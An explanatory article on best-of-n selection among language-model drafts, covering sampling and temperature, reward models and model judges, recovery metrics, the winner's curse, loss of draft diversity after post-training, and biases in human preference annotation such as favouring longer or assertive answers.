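# Selecting the best of several model-generated drafts

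## How one draft is chosen from many

A language model usually gives different answers when it receives the same request twice, and best-of-n selection makes use of this variation. The model writes n drafts for one prompt, and a selector (a person, a second model, a vote or a test) picks one. Researchers also call the procedure reranking or rejection sampling, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

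Selecting among drafts does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, fixed during training, that determine what it writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train models on people's preferences, lists as advantages that the method is simple, needs no extra training and works with almost any model. All of the benefit has to come from the choice of draft, but a selector can seldom measure quality directly, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy score. To check whether it chose well, researchers evaluate its picks with a better and usually more expensive measure, called the gold score.

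### Why one prompt gives many drafts

A model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a process called sampling, the program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. The probabilities for each new token depend on all the earlier tokens, so two drafts that first differ at the third word can end with different plots or different proofs.

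A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If z_i is the model's number for token i, the probability of that token at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature T = 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73%. This rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability approaches 100% and the drafts become nearly identical, so a selector has no meaningful choice to make.

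Experimenters usually also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. *REWIND* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty reasoning, drew ten drafts per problem at temperature 1.0 with k = 50. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) used a lower temperature of 0.7 with p = 0.8. These settings change how varied the pool of drafts is, so a selector's result in one paper does not transfer directly to a pool drawn with different settings.

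### The procedure

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the standard definition, which comes down to three steps and a rule for ties:

1. Draw the pool. The model writes drafts y_1 to y_n for the prompt x, each independently of the others.
2. Score the drafts. The selector gives each one a number r(x, y_i).
3. Keep the draft with the highest number.
4. If several drafts share the top score, apply a tie rule.

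The rule for breaking ties can determine which draft is chosen. *REWIND* keeps the earliest of the tied drafts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, picks among them at random and gives an example of how much quality this can lose. Four drafts have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a selector gives all four the same score, the draft it picks has an average quality of about 0.74, even though a 0.90 draft was available. Ties are rare with reward models, which output long decimals, but very common with selectors that give round scores.

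The number of drafts depends on the budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as typical. Research experiments use far more, because the researchers want to see where the method breaks. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 drafts per prompt. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at 12,500, since writing and scoring that many drafts for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. A computer can write independent drafts in parallel, so the waiting time grows much more slowly than the cost.

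### The selectors

A person can read the drafts and keep one. Several of the automatic selectors are designed to reproduce human preference, so it often serves as the reference point. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

A reward model replaces the reader with a number. Developers usually start from a language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and put in a layer that outputs a single score r. They then collect pairs of drafts for the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the scores to those labels:

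P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

The formula gives a draft a 50% chance of beating another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. This is the same curve as in the two-token example at temperature 1. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made, by minimizing the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(preferred draft beats the other) over all the pairs.

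The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. A 3.2 on one prompt also need not indicate the same quality as a 3.2 on another, because both drafts in a training pair answer the same prompt. This is not a problem for best-of-n, which only needs the right order among drafts for the same prompt.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate or compare drafts. In pointwise judging, it rates each draft separately, as when Landesberg had GPT-5 mark each draft from 0 to 100 in his main experiment. Pairwise judging shows the judge two drafts at a time, and listwise judging shows it the whole pool. One way to get a single winner from pairwise verdicts is a knockout tournament, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes in a system called PairJudge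 RM. A knockout among 16 drafts takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120.

A judge that is good at comparing two drafts can still fail to pick the best of several. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges on the work of AI research agents, found that accuracy was lower when the judge had to pick the verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a judge that gets 80% of pairs right, with independent errors, ranks the best draft above all of five rivals only 33% of the time.

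Voting keeps the most common final answer among the drafts, without judging the quality of any draft. If seven of ten drafts end in 42, the answer is 42. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) point out that the method works poorly for code and open-ended writing, where the drafts often have no common form of answer to count.

A verifier checks whether a draft is correct. Tests run a program and compare its output with the expected one; a proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line. Other verifiers are trained models. Outcome reward models score the final answer, while process reward models score each step of the reasoning, so their step scores must be combined into one. *From Correctness to Utility* tried the average and the minimum for its process reward model, and the minimum picked better drafts. Several drafts may pass a pass-or-fail check, in which case another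 method must choose among them.

The signal that takes the least compute is the writing model's own confidence, though models are often confident in wrong answers. For its best-of-ten comparison, *REWIND* ranked drafts by the average log-probability the model assigned to their tokens. Shyamal and colleagues tested a range of such confidence measures and found that many performed close to random choice.

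### Measuring a selector

Random choice and perfect selection are the lower and upper reference points for any result. Random choice gives every draft in the pool an equal chance, so its expected gold score is the pool's average, which is how *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) computes it. Perfect selection, which papers often call the oracle, always takes the draft with the highest gold score.

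Choosing at random from forty drafts should do no better than asking for a single draft. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested this and found that the average score of a pool stayed close to the score of a single response at every pool size. The drafts picked by its model judges beat a single response by 7.8 points on average with pools of four and by 17.2 points with pools of forty, and all of that gain came from the selection.

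Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the selector picks the draft with the highest gold score. When one of n drafts is clearly best, random guessing picks it 1/n of the time, so the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing n. An accuracy of 30% is only slightly better than chance with four drafts, where chance is 25%, but far better with forty, where chance is 2.5%.

Recovery measures how much of the available gain the selector captured. Landesberg defines it as

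recovery = (selector's picks − random choice) / (perfect selection − random choice)

where each term is an average gold score over all prompts. Suppose that random choice averages 6.0, perfect selection averages 8.0 and a judge's picks average 6.5. The judge gained 0.5 of a possible 2.0, a recovery of 25%. Zero means the judge did no better than luck, and a judge whose picks averaged 5.8 would have a recovery of −10%.

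The two measures can differ sharply. In a pool with gold scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.30, a selector that always picks the second-best draft has a top-1 accuracy of zero but a recovery of 93%, because that draft scores only 0.02 below the best. On Landesberg's pool of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the same selector has a recovery of −27%. Recovery is usually more informative for someone who wants a good draft.

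Recovery can fall even when the judge's picks get better, because perfect selection also improves as the pool grows. If more drafts raised perfect selection from 8.0 to 9.0 and the judge's picks from 6.5 to 6.6, recovery would drop from 25% to 20%.

Perfect selection is also only as good as the gold score used to define it. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as their gold standard because human labels cost too much. Landesberg's main experiment used stored reference scores, and one of his smaller experiments used labels from another language model. A recovery of 100% in such a study means full agreement with the reference, which may not reflect what readers want.

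### Where people use it

Coding agents offer the clearest public examples. Anthropic's 2025 launch page for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a "high compute" mode for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The system made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the repository's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. It solved 82.0% of the problems, against 77.2% for the ordinary set-up. The page does not separate the contribution of the tests from that of the scoring model. It also mentions unspecified "additional complexity", so the 4.8-point gain may not come from selection alone.

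The research group Stanford Scaling Intelligence built a similar multi-stage selection system for the same kind of problem. Its agent produced ten candidate edits, each with a model-written test. The system narrowed the edits to three by voting based on those tests, then chose one in a separate selection stage.

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the user chooses among the drafts. Users can request up to four attempts at one task, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, and OpenAI's command reference still listed the option in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement of the feature, quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited users to explore the solutions and "pick the best approach". A writing tool that shows three versions of a paragraph and lets the author keep one works the same way.

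Question-answering services can run the whole procedure without users seeing it. *Time to REFLECT* reports that many deployment pipelines generate several candidates and return the one with the highest judge score.

Selection also produces training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a loop of generating many responses, keeping the best, training the model to imitate them, and repeating. Selection errors matter more here than in a chat, where a poor pick gives one user a worse answer, because the next version of the model learns any consistent bias in the selector.

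Statistical translation systems in the 2000s already produced lists of candidate translations and used a second model to reorder them. OpenAI researchers applied reward models trained on human preferences to summaries in 2020, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and to WebGPT, a question-answering system that searched the web, in 2021. Later papers on best-of-n routinely cite both.

### What decides the result

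How much selection can improve the result depends on how much the drafts differ in quality. If every draft deserves a 6, even a perfect selector can only return a 6. The amount of variation depends on the sampling temperature and the task. A request for a short story leaves much more room for a better draft than a request for the capital of France.

How much of the possible improvement a selector achieves depends on how well it can tell better drafts from worse ones. It has to rank drafts for the same prompt, which is harder than telling easy prompts from hard ones. Landesberg shows that a judge can seem to perform decently when scored across prompts yet do poorly at ranking drafts within one. Random errors reduce the improvement, and systematic errors, such as a bias toward longer drafts, skew which drafts are chosen.

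The strength of selection also matters, and in practice it depends on n, the number of drafts. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent draft, but it is also more likely to contain a mediocre one that gets a very high score because of a flaw in the scoring, and best-of-n will pick that draft. When Gao and colleagues selected more strongly by a learned reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

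## How much a noisy score can gain

Selecting by an imperfect score still improves on random choice, and a short formula gives the size of the improvement if the scores behave well. The formula assumes that gold quality and proxy score are jointly normal among drafts for the same prompt. Each then has a bell-shaped distribution, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Under this assumption

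expected gain over random choice = ρ × σ × E[max of n]

The spread σ is the standard deviation of gold quality among drafts for one prompt. If the drafts differ by about half a point on a ten-point scale, σ is about 0.5. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures how closely the scores follow quality among those drafts, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. E[max of n] is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It depends only on n, the number of drafts.

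### Deriving the formula

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the result in a few lines. Rescale the proxy scores so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the score of draft i p_i. The gold quality of that draft is then

g_i = μ + σ × (ρ p_i + √(1 − ρ²) z_i)

where μ is the average quality of the model's drafts for the prompt. The term z_i, also standard normal, covers everything about quality that the score misses, and it is independent of all the scores. Best-of-n looks only at the scores, so the winning draft's z is zero on average, like any other draft's. Its p is the largest of n standard normal draws. The winner's expected quality is therefore μ + σρE[max of n], and random choice gives μ. In simulations with 20,000 trials per setting, Reddy and Karmakar's results stayed within 0.011σ of the formula.

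The table gives the gain in units of σ for a weak and a fairly good selector.

| Drafts | E[max of n] | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 1.41 |

Choosing from four drafts with the better selector gains 0.62σ, more than the 0.53σ gained by choosing from sixteen with the weaker one. The weaker selector would need about 31 drafts to gain 0.62σ. Doubling ρ doubles the gain at any pool size, but each doubling of the number of drafts raises the gain by a smaller percentage. For very large pools, E[max of n] grows extremely slowly, like √(2 ln n).

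A perfect selector has ρ = 1 and gains σE[max of n]. Dividing a noisy selector's gain by this amount leaves ρ, so in this model recovery, the share of the perfect selector's gain that a selector captures, equals the within-prompt correlation for any number of drafts. In Reddy and Karmakar's simulation, a selector with ρ = 0.5 captured 50.2% of the perfect selector's gain even with 4,096 drafts. If a real selector's recovery falls steadily as the pool grows, the normal model does not describe that selector.

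Reddy and Karmakar also calculate how many drafts an imperfect selector needs to match a perfect one choosing from n drafts. Their exact calculation shows that a selector with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 drafts to match perfect selection from four. The same method predicted the pool sizes in their simulations to within 3.4%. For very large pools, the number needed approaches n raised to the power 1/ρ², but this approximation is poor for a pool as small as the one in the example, where it gives 256.

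Some evidence suggests that real reward models behave roughly like this. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a much larger one. They found that selection resembled picking from independent normal draws with noisy feedback. The gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, as long as selection was strong enough to use them. So a selector's training data limits how much it can gain, and generating more drafts does not raise that limit.

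### The winner's curse

The draft with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests. Suppose each score is the draft's true quality plus independent noise, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the top-scoring draft of sixteen has a score 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50 above average. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71, so that draft's true quality is only 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25 above average, and the other half of its lead in score is noise.

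More generally, when the score is quality plus independent noise, only a fraction ρ² of the winner's lead reflects higher quality, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. At ρ = 0.3, that fraction is 9%. The pick is still better than a random draft, but by much less than its score suggests.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the chosen option should be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Its simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are each worth zero, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error.

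Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because a better option needs less luck to win. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figures, which had shown disappointment shrinking too quickly. With neighbouring options one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. A selector can therefore choose well and still overstate the quality of its choice. At two standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21.

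Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to pull each estimate back toward the average. In the example with sixteen drafts, multiplying the winner's lead of 2.50 by ρ² = 0.5 gives the right answer, 1.25. This correction helps someone decide whether the best draft is good enough to use or whether to pay for another batch. Applying the same correction to every draft does not change their order, so the same draft still wins. The order can change only if some drafts' scores are less reliable than others and need a larger correction.

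Correcting a judge's average error can make its worst errors larger. Reddy and Karmakar adjusted a model judge's scores for computer programs to match test results, without changing their order. The average error on new problems fell by 30%. But the judge's scores had been too low overall, so the adjustment raised most of them, including those of bad programs the judge had already overrated. For the programs it had overrated most, the average overestimate rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

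### Why the drafts are often so similar

The gain is proportional to σ, which is small when the drafts are nearly equal in quality. A mistake that appears in every draft lowers μ, and selection cannot remove it.

Near-duplicates also reduce the effective number of drafts. If a pool of sixteen contains four different ideas, each written out four times with nearly the same quality, perfect selection gains about 1.03σ, the same as with four independent drafts. The formula's figure of 1.77σ assumes that all sixteen drafts are independent.

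Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial stage of learning to predict text, makes drafts more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. They drew sixteen drafts per prompt on fifteen tasks and compared them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average distance between two drafts, where 0 means identical meaning, fell from 0.32 in the original model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished chat model. The effective number of different drafts among the sixteen fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

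Preference training caused only part of this. In the chat model, imitating example answers removed 38% of the original distance, and training on preferred and rejected answers removed another 23%. In the reasoning model, imitation removed 62% and preference training only another 4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since the reasoning model had learned from the outputs of just two other models.

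Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers. Among correct answers alone, only 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following exact instructions.

The trade-off between average quality and variety was sharpest for stories. Training cut the effective number of different stories from 6.9 to about 2.6, leaving a selector less to choose from, but a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The reasoning model's stories also used more varied words than the original model's while being more alike in meaning, so a reader who skims several drafts may overestimate how much choice there is.

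These distances in meaning are only indirect evidence about σ, because two stories with different plots can be equally good and two versions of the same plot can differ greatly in execution. Measuring σ directly requires scoring several drafts for the same prompt with the gold measure.

Researchers also disagree about how severe the sameness is. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models repeat themselves and each other to a striking degree on open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same prompt will look alike because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the earlier paper's main similarity threshold. The earlier paper's pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the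 effect remains, but neither paper has a human comparison.

The concentration can be strong even by the sceptics' count. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The chance that four of these answers, drawn at random, would all mention a river is about 42%. The researchers chose time because the earlier paper had used it, and it turned out to be one of the least varied of their twelve topics.

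### Temperature, prompts and mixed models

Making drafts more varied may also change their average quality, and the expected quality of the pick, μ + ρσE[max of n], depends on both the average μ and the spread σ. With sixteen drafts and ρ = 0.5, an extra 0.1 of spread adds 0.088 to the pick, so it helps only if the average falls by less than that. With four drafts and ρ = 0.3, the same extra spread adds only 0.031, so a weaker selector can tolerate less of a drop in average quality.

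Raising the temperature shows the trade-off. *CarBoN* (2025) tested a small Llama model on competition mathematics at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, with up to 64 drafts. Lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6, but at the lowest settings extra drafts added almost nothing. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that, across thirteen models, the best temperature for best-of-n was on average 0.09 higher than for majority voting. This makes sense because a vote needs many good drafts to agree, while best-of-n needs only one good draft that the selector can find.

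The best temperature varies between questions. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of at least sixteen temperatures. The chance that a single answer was correct almost always had one peak across temperatures, but the location of that peak differed between questions. Mixing temperatures within a pool can therefore help, and the best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some pool sizes. Choosing one temperature to suit the number of drafts recovered much of that advantage, so most users don't need a mixture. These figures count a pool as successful if any answer in it is correct, so a real selector would gain less.

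Rewording the prompt does little to vary the responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, paraphrasing 30 requests changed the similarity between responses by only 0.04 across 42 models. Asking for variety directly works better. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025), a model wrote several candidates either in one pass or one after another with the earlier ones in view. Both methods gave more varied answers than independent sampling, at comparable quality.

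Prompting for variety does not undo the effect of training. For stories that began "Once upon a time", *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that instruction-trained models remained much less varied than the original models, even when they brainstormed first or were asked to write several varied stories at once. Larger trained models were usually less varied than smaller ones. Developers can also train for variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded quality and variety together and got drafts that were better and more varied than those from ordinary reward training.

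Using several models widens the pool's spread too, but a weaker model lowers its average. If two models each have a spread of 1 and the second is worse by 1 on average, a pool with equal numbers from each has an average 0.5 below the stronger model's and a spread of only 1.12. With sixteen drafts and ρ = 0.5, the pick from the mixed pool is about 0.49 above the stronger model's average, compared with 0.88 if all sixteen drafts come from the stronger model.

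Experiments with mixed models fit this arithmetic. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that drafts from a single strong model often beat drafts from a mixture, particularly when the models differed in quality. Its systems, however, merged the drafts into a new answer instead of picking one. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that choosing the right model for each request helped most. A second model could add a little, but using more than two did not make the answers more varied.

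A mixed pool may also contain good answers that the selector fails to find. In one group of models that *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested, the best single model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, and perfect selection among all the models' answers would have reached 90.3%. A trained selector reached 79.7%, a gain of only 0.9 points out of a possible 11.5.

### Where the formula breaks down

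The formula assumes that the selector's errors are independent from draft to draft, but many drafts can share the same error. An error common to the whole pool is harmless because it does not change the order, but an error that favours some drafts over others causes problems. If half of sixteen equally good drafts have a confident tone and the selector gives a large bonus for confidence, it is effectively choosing from only eight. If the confident drafts are also worse on average, the selector favours the worse half every time. Adding more models does not guarantee independent errors either. *Wavering Oracles* found that its models failed together so often that they were equivalent to far fewer independent models.

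Quality may also be skewed. If one draft in ten is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, the average is 0.9 and σ is 0.3. Perfect selection from sixteen drafts can then gain only 0.1, or 0.33σ. If instead one draft in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, σ is still 0.3, but perfect selection from sixteen gains 0.71, or 2.4σ. The normal model predicts 1.77σ in both cases. Where answers are either right or wrong, coverage is a better guide to what selection could achieve.

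The ordinary correlation can also mislead, because it depends on the size of the score differences, while best-of-n uses only their order. Reddy and Karmakar had a weak model judge score programs without running them. Its scores had an ordinary correlation of about 0.12 with the test results, yet its picks from 32 drafts had 0.74 of the quality of perfect selection. That figure overstates the judge's skill, since it is a ratio of total quality and random picks would also have scored above zero. But the judge also gave many programs similar high scores, which lowered the ordinary correlation more than it disturbed the order. When the researchers used a rank correlation and the actual distribution of quality, their median prediction error on 21 problems fell from 0.79 to 0.04. Ranks among drafts for the same prompt are therefore a better basis for estimating ρ for best-of-n.

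Rank correlation summarizes the whole pool, but best-of-n depends most on the few drafts at the top. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if drafts are either right or wrong and the score errors are normal, the chance of a wrong pick shrinks toward zero as the pool grows. This result no longer holds if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution. The quality of the pick can then stall or fall as the pool grows.

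## What people prefer when they compare drafts

Developers often build automatic selectors to reproduce human preferences. If the people making the comparisons favour longer or more confident drafts over better ones, those selectors will tend to do the same.

### Collecting the comparisons

In the most common task, an annotator reads a prompt and two drafts and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, gave this task to 16 graduates who had passed a qualifying test and collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs. A judgment took about three minutes on average, and 4.9% were ties. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of 30 models in ten Indian languages, had workers compare answers on a smartphone and record a spoken reason for each choice. Each item took about five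 minutes.

Annotators can also rate each draft on a scale, which takes only n judgments for n drafts. Most of the annotators in *PARIKSHA* found this harder than comparing pairs, because they had to check every aspect of an answer and search online to check for invented facts. Alternatively, annotators can rank the whole pool, and a ranking of four drafts shows which draft they prefer in each of the six pairs.

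In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed annotators two drafts side by side and had them score each from 1 to 5. Earlier research had found that annotators agreed most when they scored several outputs for the same input together, but the team expected that scoring five at once would tire annotators and make them less engaged.

### How often annotators agree

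In *HREF*, one annotator's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice. Agreement was highest for reasoning over tables of numbers (74.3%) and lowest for open questions (59.5%). *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, reports that people agreed close to 80% of the time on 300 pairs, above the 60 to 75% that Coste and colleagues gave as typical.

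Raw percentages are hard to compare because some agreement happens by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Watts and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 among people comparing pairs of answers, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the three options (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, raw agreement would be about 69%.

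Kappa can mislead when nearly every judgment is the same. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, had two annotators check 200 pairs. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero.

Agreement on ratings depends on how good the drafts are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two trained annotators scored the same Korean answers from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores 52.2% of the time and differed by one point another 30.7%. They agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best, which is a problem for best-of-n because it depends on telling the best drafts apart. The pairs in *HREF*, *TaP* and *PARIKSHA* compare outputs from different models. Drafts from a single model are usually closer in quality, so annotators probably agree about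 them less often.

### What disagreement means

We can't tell from an agreement rate whether annotators disagreed because some made mistakes or because their preferences differed. Suppose one draft is better and each annotator independently recognizes this 75% of the time. One annotator will then match the majority of three others about 67% of the time, the same rate as in *HREF*. The rate would also be 67% if nobody made mistakes and 75% of annotators preferred one draft while the rest preferred the other.

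Much disagreement seems to be a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets and found sensible reasons on both sides. Annotators differed over how to organize an answer, how much expertise to assume in the reader, and whether the model should have refused. Some requests depended on personal taste. Dataset builders sometimes drop such cases. The HelpSteer2 team, which built one of the two datasets, dropped samples with high disagreement.

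Carelessness explains less than one might expect, at least among screened workers. Hosking and colleagues mixed in drafts written for a different prompt, and annotators rated them below the proper draft more than 97% of the time. But attentive annotators may still lack firm opinions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded choices between two texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, though it does not prove that they were arbitrary, since people may have had real reasons at the time and forgotten them.

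In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotations express no preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm involve values, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary judgments of quality.

Whether adding annotators helps depends on why they disagree. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If they disagree about taste, the majority vote only shows which taste is more common. And if none of them has the expertise to see an error, adding more annotators like them makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

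### Errors that a preference score misses

Hosking and colleagues tested how well a single quality score reflects specific errors. One group of annotators checked drafts for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same drafts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 drafts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly from four 2023 models.

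The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it by much less. Four types, including bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of drafts. The experiment cannot show how much readers care about fluency, because nearly all the drafts were fluent.

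Annotators' first impressions also affected their error checks. They marked drafts written for the wrong prompt as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the drafts by giving the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of drafts, excluding refusals, that each group marked as having an error.

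| Tone | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated request: crowd | Misstated request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd's ranking for factual errors is the exact reverse of the researchers'. Using the crowd's marks to avoid errors would mean choosing the assertive drafts, which had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones. The crowd missed these errors despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

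The actual difference in errors is partly due to length, since the cautious drafts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this does not show which caused the other. Drafts in complex language had fewer factual errors than drafts in simple language (18.6% against 25.0% by the researchers' count), so an impressive style is not always a bad sign.

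### Longer drafts

Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether longer answers are preferred. In one of them, *PARIKSHA*, people and the model judge, GPT-4, both chose the longer of two answers somewhat more than half the time. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one in about 60% of pairs, and people did so slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in the Indian languages tested often contained gibberish.

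Lyu and colleagues tested two crude rules, always choosing the longer draft and always choosing the shorter one, against their annotators' verdicts. The table shows how often each rule agreed with the majority of three annotators, and how often a fourth annotator did.

| Task | Another annotator | Always shorter | Always longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 67.0% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| Questions about a given text | 71.9% | 65.6% | 28.3% |
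| Open questions | 59.5% | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| Summarization | 63.4% | 56.6% | 40.5% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| Combining several documents | 62.8% | 42.8% | 54.8% |

On open questions, a rule of always choosing the shorter draft matched the majority's choice slightly more often than another person did. For brainstorming and combining documents, where extra material can be useful, people tended to prefer the longer draft.

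Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Lyu and colleagues compared every draft with one from the same strong model and chose equal numbers of longer and shorter competing drafts, which weakens any natural link between length and quality. Watts and colleagues left that link in place, so better models may have won with answers that were also longer. Many *HREF* tasks also have a short correct answer.

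Later work mostly supports a general preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several collections of human comparisons in which annotators tended to pick the longer answer. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers in pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than losing ones, and that more strongly preferred answers tended to do worse on safety-critical ratings.

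Model judges may now favor length more than people do, whereas *PARIKSHA* found a small gap in the opposite direction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, counted 419 cases in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, disagreed with people. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o chose a long answer where people had chosen a concise one.

### What style control can separate

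Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, adjusts its rankings for length and formatting. It calls the method style control. The method adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s_A − s_B + β × (difference in length) + γ × (difference in formatting)

Here p is the chance that model A's answer wins, and s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Formatting includes headers, lists and bold text. The regression finds the strengths and coefficients that best fit all the votes. *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for testing automated graders, uses the same kind of length term, and a positive β indicates a preference for longer outputs. For example, if β were 0.4 per 100 words and two equally strong models used the same formatting, an answer 100 words longer would win about 60% of the time.

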